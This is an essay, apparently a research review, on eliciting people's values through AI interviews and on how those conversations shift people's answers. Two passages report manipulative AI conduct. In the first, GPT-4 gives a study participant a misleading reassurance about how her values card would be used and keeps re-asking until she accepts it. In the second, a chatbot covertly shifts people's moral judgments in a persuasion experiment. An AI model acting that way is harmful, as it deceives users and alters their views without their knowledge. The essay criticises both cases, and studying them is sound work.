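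A small experiment in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* did test whether dialogue helps a model predict people's decisions. Nine people at the University of Waterloo explained their decisions in a few Moral Machine dilemmas. GPT-3.5 then suggested which features they seemed to be using and others they might consider, and they replied. The model correctly predicted 65% of their decisions in new dilemmas when given this dialogue, compared with 53% when given only examples of their decisions with explanations. The evidence for a difference is borderline (p = 0.05), and 53% is barely better than chance.

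In the same experiment, a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's choices, without explanations, reached 79% accuracy. At the participants' average speed, making 30 choices would take about seven minutes, while the dialogue took more than eighteen. For these dilemmas, a fixed set of questions was therefore faster and more accurate than the conversation.

The result was different when 21 other people judged whether a character in a simulated orchard was behaving respectfully. The dialogue was 68% accurate, compared with 59% for both explained examples and a network trained on 30 judgments. Participants had used twelve different features to define respect, and only two people had used exactly the same ones. A conversation may be most useful when researchers do not know in advance what people care about, unlike in a Moral Machine dilemma, where the relevant features are already known.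 However, participants judged the test cases after the dialogue, and several had revised their idea of respect in response to the model's suggestions, so some of the model's accuracy may come from predicting views it had helped to form.

### An hour of questions about oneself

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, compared adaptive and fixed follow-up questions in the same people. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour. The interview had ten open questions on topics such as values, fears, stress and relationships, followed by three to five questions based on their replies. The participants then answered 25 questions about difficult choices, including variants of the trolley problem and decisions about sharing money. Twenty-six of them also answered four fixed follow-up questions. For one, they had to name a rule they usually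 follow and describe a time they broke it.

GPT-5 used different parts of the interview to predict the answers to the 25 questions. Most questions had three to five possible answers, so a random guess at one of these would be right 20–33% of the time.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy, all 46 people | Accuracy, the 26 with both kinds of follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 39.2% | 36.5% |
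| GPT-5 with the ten main answers | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 with the main answers and adaptive follow-ups | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 with the main answers and fixed follow-ups | Not tested | 39.4% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% | 42.6% |

The adaptive questions did better than the fixed ones by less than one point, and the margin of error rules out an advantage of more than about four. With either set, GPT-5 did no better than if it had assumed that everyone agrees with the majority. The fixed follow-ups were somewhat shorter and came after the dilemmas, so the comparison was not perfectly even.

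To find out why the interviews were so unhelpful, Su and colleagues had another language model check the transcripts. For 85% of the wrong predictions, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. For example, someone might have talked at length about valuing loyalty without saying anything that showed whether they would report a friend.

The answers may also have been hard to predict. Each of five pairs of questions posed the same trade-off in two ways, and participants took the same side in only 33% of pairs. People answering at random would take the same side in about 29%, by a rough calculation from the answer options. A few options had no counterpart in the paired question, but a person's answer to one question was evidently a poor predictor of their answer to the other. Su and colleagues did not repeat any question unchanged, so it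 is unclear how much any interview could have predicted.

Interviews do better at predicting general opinions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised in 2026 with newer models) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, using an AI voice interviewer. They also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire covering politics, religion and family life. A language model predicted 69.4% of their survey answers from the interview and 69.3% from their answers to other survey questions, compared with 60.4% from demographic details. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

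So a fixed questionnaire was as informative as a two-hour conversation. Combining them raised accuracy to 72.8%, so each contained information the other lacked. Neither improved predictions of what people did with real money in games involving sharing and trust. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for consumer opinions. Adaptive interviews drew longer and deeper answers than fixed questions but predicted reactions to advertising no better.

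These findings are compatible with the gains on the bread question, because GPT-4 asked directly about the kind of decision it would have to predict, while Su's interviewer asked people about themselves. Asking about similar decisions may matter more than adapting the questions to the person. Su and colleagues recommend using short scenarios that resemble the target decisions, which would make interviews more like the dilemmas they were meant to improve on.

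### Was a principle learned?

If an interview works only when it stays close to the test cases, successful predictions are weak evidence that the model has learned a principle. Two people could give the same verdicts on many bread cases for different reasons. One might think taking something is permissible only if somebody would otherwise lack a basic necessity, while the other might think it is permissible whenever it does more good than harm.

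| Case | Only for basic needs | Whenever it does more good than harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking bread from a supermarket for a starving child | Permissible | Permissible |
| Breaking into a closed shop for bread you could afford tomorrow | Wrong | Wrong |
| Taking bread for a starving child from an equally hungry family | Permissible | Wrong |
| Sneaking into a half-empty cinema | Wrong | Permissible |

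A model could predict every verdict in the top two rows without information about which principle the person holds. A good interviewer would think of the third case, which is a reason to have a model generate questions. The fourth case is not about bread, so the GATE experiment could not have tested it.

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a study by a different team, did test predictions across topics. A chatbot interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and zoning, and GPT-4o predicted whether they thought a given factor, such as more reliable technology, would increase or reduce their support for a policy. It was right 74.7% of the time when it had read the person's interview on the same topic, but only 58.6% when it had read their interview on another topic, about the same as with demographic details alone (58.5%).

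The researchers conclude that the model was matching associations within a topic and had not learned how the person reasons. That is plausible, but some people may have no principle that covers both cameras and building permits. Many of the questions also concerned practical effects more than values. A fairer test of the bread interviews would use closely related acts, such as taking medicine or sleeping in an empty building. The model could also write down the principle it inferred and ask whether the person accepts it, since GATE otherwise leaves any principle implicit in the transcript.

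Even a principle that covered every act of theft would not determine what the person thinks about policy. Someone can believe that a hungry parent does nothing wrong by taking a loaf and still want the law to forbid it. In the GATE experiment, this person would look the same as someone who wanted to make stealing food legal.

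## Longer conversations about values and their effect on the answers

In the five-minute interviews about stealing bread, each person's principle was left implicit in the transcript. In moral graph elicitation, a chatbot writes a summary of a person's values, and the person can correct the wording before other people judge it. Researchers have also tried to infer values from a month of casual chat and from a role-playing game. Longer exchanges let people show more of what they care about, but also make it easier for the other party to change it.

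### Building a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed the method to produce a set of values for training language models. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding merely practical ones. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open, which is merely practical, and that it is intimate enough for a proper conversation, which shows what they care about.

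Klingefjord and colleagues' method records a value on a "values card", which has a title, a summary and a short list of things a person pays attention to when choosing. These cards separate views that go by the same name. For example, one card about honesty lists doubts about the evidence for a claim, while another lists precise phrasing that prevents misunderstanding.

Each participant went through these steps:

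1. They picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and one was about the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021. They then said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.
2. GPT-4 interviewed them. If they gave a slogan or a rule, it asked what good the rule serves, when they had lived by it themselves, or whom they admired for doing so, and what they or that person had paid attention to.
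3. GPT-4 wrote a values card, and participants could ask for changes. If the card closely matched an existing one, the software showed them the existing card instead.
4. They read three stories by GPT-4, each about someone who stops choosing by one value and starts choosing by another. For each story, they said whether the person had become wiser.

When a majority said yes, the software drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation. The arrows make up the moral graph. "Wiser" means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. For example, participants thought a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, since both aim at a child's sense of achievement. They saw no such improvement between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment.

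The software finds the winning values with PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. A value gains more from an arrow that comes from a highly ranked value. If some people judge B wiser than A and others judge C wiser than B, C benefits from both sets of votes, even though nobody compared C with A.

The 500 participants were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation, and their median time was 15 minutes. Of these participants, 97% arrived at a card. The graph contained 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Those values form 3,570 pairs, so most pairs were not directly connected by an arrow. Many of these pairs belong to different questions and may never need comparing.

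### What participants endorsed

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said the process had represented them well. The researchers also showed people their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. Two comparison groups of 300 people used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's, and gave lower ratings on the same questions.

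The paper's main results present the 89% as agreement that a value had ended up in a fair position, but an appendix presents it as the share of people who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. These claims are very different, because someone can lose a fair vote and still think the majority is wrong. The question the researchers describe supports only the first claim.

People's approval of their own card is also weaker evidence than it seems, and not only because people sometimes defend ratings they never gave. Klingefjord and colleagues publish a transcript in which a participant first said that an abortion would be murder. Answering a question from GPT-4 about her own experience, she explained that she had once thought she was pregnant, had been scared, and now relied on the Bible for guidance. GPT-4 then generated a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should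 help users follow their religious beliefs.

She approved of this for Christians but objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users, and asked again. She said no, and it asked once more. When she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", it thanked her and accepted the value without changing the card. GPT-4's reassurance about other users was misleading, since the graph is meant to shape how a model treats everyone.

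Her opening statement, that abortion is wrong because it kills, was already an abstract ethical preference, but the card doesn't mention it. Klingefjord and colleagues regard such statements as ideology and count the change as a success because the card is less divisive. But two people could both endorse a card about supporting a frightened girl and hold opposite views on abortion. A researcher who wanted to know those views would learn more from a statement like her first one than from the card.

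Another problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A simple check would be to show other participants the same change in reverse, with a parent who moves from igniting curiosity to instilling discipline. If most people approved of both stories, the arrow would reflect how GPT-4 wrote them more than what the participants value.

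The researchers also hoped that the graph would identify wise values without anyone choosing experts in advance. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as the researchers added more participants' votes, but fell slightly when they simply counted votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question, and 78% of the 60 conversations produced a different value.

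### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Klingefjord and colleagues had no independent record of their participants' values. The next two studies of conversation with chatbots had one, from the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes 19 basic values, which fall into four groups, and arranges them in a circle. People who care about one value tend to care about its neighbours, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

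| Group | Main concerns | Focus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness to change | Independence, novelty, pleasure | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Care for others, equality, tolerance, nature | Social |

The questionnaire has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value. For example, one describes a person who thinks it is important to be wealthy, and another describes a person who thinks it is important to care for nature. Respondents rate each portrait from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

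Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average over all the items:

score for a value = average rating of its three portraits − average rating of all 57 portraits

Suppose two people both average 4.7 on the nature portraits. One averages 4.0 overall and so scores +0.7, which means nature matters more to that person than most things do. The other averages 5.2 overall and so scores −0.5. The scores therefore show priorities, which most moral questionnaires leave out, but not how much of one value a person would give up for another. The questionnaire also covers much more than ethics, since wanting pleasure or wealth is not a moral view.

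### A month of chat with "Day"

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether a language model could fill in this questionnaire for people after reading their everyday conversations. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. The participants chatted with "Day", a bot running on Claude Sonnet 4, whose instructions told it to behave like a curious friend and did not mention values. On average, they sent the bot 159 messages over 24 days, about hobbies, work, family and whatever else came up.

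A language model then answered all 57 items on each person's behalf. It gave the same rating as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Across the 19 values, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

These figures probably overstate how much the model learned about individuals. A model that answered 4 to every item would be within one point whenever a person answered 3, 4 or 5. Most people also put caring for friends and family above power, so a profile of the average person would correlate with almost anyone's. Yun and colleagues also report agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It averages about 0.25 across the 19 values. For the value of thinking for oneself, the model came within one point 75% of the time, but the corrected figure was 0.01.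 The model evidently predicted that people value independent thought, but not who values it more than others do.

Each participant then compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's. Fifteen preferred the chart from their own answers, and five preferred the model's. One of the five had misread some questionnaire items. Another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale and that the model had been more decisive on her behalf. People who preferred their own chart often said that Day had seen only part of their lives.

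The model made some errors by assuming that people cared little about things they hadn't mentioned. One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country at 5, while the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. After reading this explanation, he said the model was right and that he just didn't think about it. Someone can value national security without mentioning it to a friend, so his original answer may well have been better. In another case, the model inferred a lack of interest in wealth partly from a mention of a cheap kebab.

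The explanations could also be useful. One woman rated caring for nature at 5 on the questionnaire, but the model gave her a 2 based on her chats. She concluded that she cares about nature but does little for it. Both scores were informative, because her questionnaire answer reflected an ideal and her chats reflected her habits.

In the part of the study most relevant to abstract ethical preferences, a language model wrote answers to general questions in each participant's name. One question was about the responsibilities of the wealthy, and another was about whether a thriving society depends more on community bonds or on individual freedom. Participants rated the answers from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) without knowing what each answer was based on.

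| Basis for the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 |
| The person's 19 questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| Values opposite to the person's | 2.85 | 3.10 |

On these questions, 19 numbers from a 20-minute questionnaire worked about as well as a month of conversation. With only 20 people, the gap on the second question could be due to chance. The ratings also combine opinion and tone, since either could make an answer seem "like me". Some participants said an answer stated what they believed in words they would never use.

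### Predicting privacy choices from a game

Casual chat may never touch on the values a researcher wants to study, but a game can put people in situations where those values matter. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, had two groups, ten people in total aged 21 to 66, play a role-playing game about digital privacy. The players acted as themselves, while a researcher told the story and played the other characters. In one of the eight main scenes, a concierge asks for help with setting up an email account and avoiding fraudulent advertisements. The players must decide whether to spend time helping him, without knowing that he has a useful clue.

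Players kept diaries of their decisions and reasons, and afterwards discussed how the game compared with their own experiences. The researchers gave GPT-4o this material and their own notes. They told it to act as an anthropologist and write a profile of each player, including tensions between what the person said and did. A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions about new situations, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer to get a discount at a café.

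GPT-4o predicted 81% of the answers correctly. Its accuracy was 68% with the players' material and a description of the game but no anthropological instructions, and 51% with only the players' material. The last figure is no better than chance, which is surprising given how much the model had read about each person.

Ten people answering ten questions gives only 100 answers, so the anthropological instructions made a difference of 13 answers. De Ninno and colleagues don't compare these results with simply guessing the most common answer to each question. Such guesses might do well, because the example questions they publish all ask whether to take a fairly obvious risk. The researchers also based the questions on the game's own scenarios, so the results don't show whether the profiles would work for other subjects. Even on privacy, GPT-4o got only six out of ten answers right for a player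 with a background in law enforcement. This player had seemed confident and knowledgeable during the game but then chose to scan the QR code.

Many of the ten answers may also reflect caution more than ethics. Someone who refuses to enter card details on an unfamiliar website is protecting their money, whatever they think about privacy as a right. The scene with the concierge is closer to an ethical choice, but the players discussed it as a group, so one player's decision to help him may have been another player's idea.

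The game also changed some of the players. One routinely used public Wi-Fi and learned about its risks while playing. GPT-4o correctly predicted that this person would not enter card details on an unfamiliar website, because they "now" trusted only official channels. The game itself may have produced that attitude. The study had no questions before the game and no group that didn't play, so it can't show which attitudes players already had and which came from the game.

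### A shift towards personal values

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured this kind of effect directly in an experiment whose plan they had registered in advance. Their 200 American participants went through three phases in one session. In each phase, they read a real dilemma from someone seeking advice, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and rated 19 portraits from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, one for each value. The dilemma and portraits were different in each phase. One dilemma was about a better-paid job in another city when the person's partner wanted to stay. Another was about a 23-year-old who wanted to move out but provided most of the care for a disabled sibling.

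Only the second phase differed between groups. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or promote any value. The fourth group read a fixed text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the dilemma and was assembled from the three models' output.

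The main outcome was personal focus, the average for openness to change and self-enhancement minus the average for conservation and self-transcendence. Rahman and colleagues compared how much it changed in each group:

effect of the conversation = (change in the chat group) − (change in the reading group)

Immediately after the conversation, the effect was a shift toward personal values of 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These shifts are 0.37 to 0.51 times the typical spread between people, which would move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentile. All three groups started on the social side of the scale and ended on the personal side.

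Most of the shift came from self-enhancement scores, which cover achievement and power. They rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the reading group. Self-transcendence scores fell, largely because the scoring method subtracts each person's average rating, which had risen. The raw ratings for caring about others hardly changed.

By the third phase, a few minutes later, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Roughly a third of this decline occurred because the reading group's scores kept moving towards personal values. Participants had also moved on to a new dilemma, so the effect may have faded with time or may have applied only to the dilemma they had discussed.

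It is unclear why all three models had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models favour Western, individualistic values, as earlier studies of their output have found. But people whose advice borrowed more from the chat did not shift more, so the study doesn't identify a mechanism. The effect might also come from thinking about the dilemmas for longer. In each one, a person's plans conflicted with the wishes or needs of family or a partner, and more thought might lead anyone to sympathise with that person's ambitions. The chat groups spent about four minutes longer on the second phase than the reading group did.

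This short-lived shift still matters for elicitation, because an interviewer usually records people's values during or straight after a conversation. Participants' ratings of how good, likeable or trustworthy the model was did not significantly predict how far their values moved, so an interviewer could not have relied on those ratings to detect the shift.

### Telling reflection from influence

The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. Their judgments moved in the intended direction, stricter or more lenient, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. After two weeks the effects had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1 standard deviations. Participants did not realise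 that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and rated it no more convincing than a control chatbot that produced no change.

A conversation that helps someone reflect also changes their answers, so a change alone doesn't show that anything went wrong. A friend who asks what you would regret in ten years, for example, may help you find a view you are happy to keep. A lasting change doesn't show that someone has reflected either, because the persuasive chatbot's effects were still growing after two weeks. Asking people whether they endorse their new answer is a reasonable but inconclusive safeguard, since the man who gave up his view on national security also endorsed his new answer.

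When a longer conversation changes someone's answers, the change should depend mainly on the person and the question if it comes from reflection, and on who is asking if it comes from influence. A study can test for this difference only if it has the right comparison group.

| What the comparison group does | What a difference from the chat group would show |
| --- | --- |
| Answers twice with no conversation in between | The session changed people's answers by more than retesting does |
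| Chats about something else | Discussing the issue matters, beyond the effect of chatting |
| Reads a fixed text about the issue | The live exchange matters, or the extra time and content that come with it |
| Writes replies to fixed, neutral questions for the same length of time | The interviewer adds something to what people work out alone |
| Talks to an interviewer with the opposite leaning | The interviewer's leaning affects the answers |

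The persuasion experiment and the experiment by Rahman and colleagues each used only one of these comparisons. According to Rahman and colleagues, the control chats in the persuasion experiment were about unrelated topics, so they can't show what a neutral discussion of the same scenarios would have done. The fixed text in their own experiment controls for reading AI-written considerations, but not for the extra time or any new ideas the models introduced. They recommend a control group that spends the same time on the task.

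The last two rows of the table are the most informative for elicitation, especially together. Suppose doctors rate from 1 to 7 whether hospitals should share equipment equally even if fewer patients get treatment, and the average is 4.0. One group then writes about the question without an interviewer, and its average rises to 4.5. A second group talks to an interviewer who leans towards equality, and its average rises to 5.3. A third talks to one who leans towards efficiency, and its average falls to 3.7. Together, the two interviewed groups also average 4.5, so thinking about the question seems to raise agreement by half a point regardless of who asks. The 1.6-point gap between the two interviewed groups is due to the interviewers.

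That gap need not be the result of manipulation, because each interviewer may have offered good arguments that the other left out. The researchers could test this by having the two groups swap interviewers. If both groups then settle at about the same rating, the gap probably arose because each had heard only some of the arguments. If the doctors simply move towards the view of whichever interviewer they spoke to last, the ratings are weak evidence of their own views. The researchers should also ask everyone again some weeks later, using a questionnaire that neither interviewer had any part in. They should look at individuals as well as averages, since the bread study's finding of no shift rested on group averages alone.

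Comparing three commercial models is a weaker version of this test, because they may all lean the same way. A better version would give two versions of one model opposite leanings. In moral graph elicitation, researchers could randomly assign people who open with similar statements about abortion to one of these two interviewers, then compare the values cards. If one interviewer produced mostly cards about faith and the other mostly cards about autonomy, the interviewer would have shaped the cards more than the people who approved them did.
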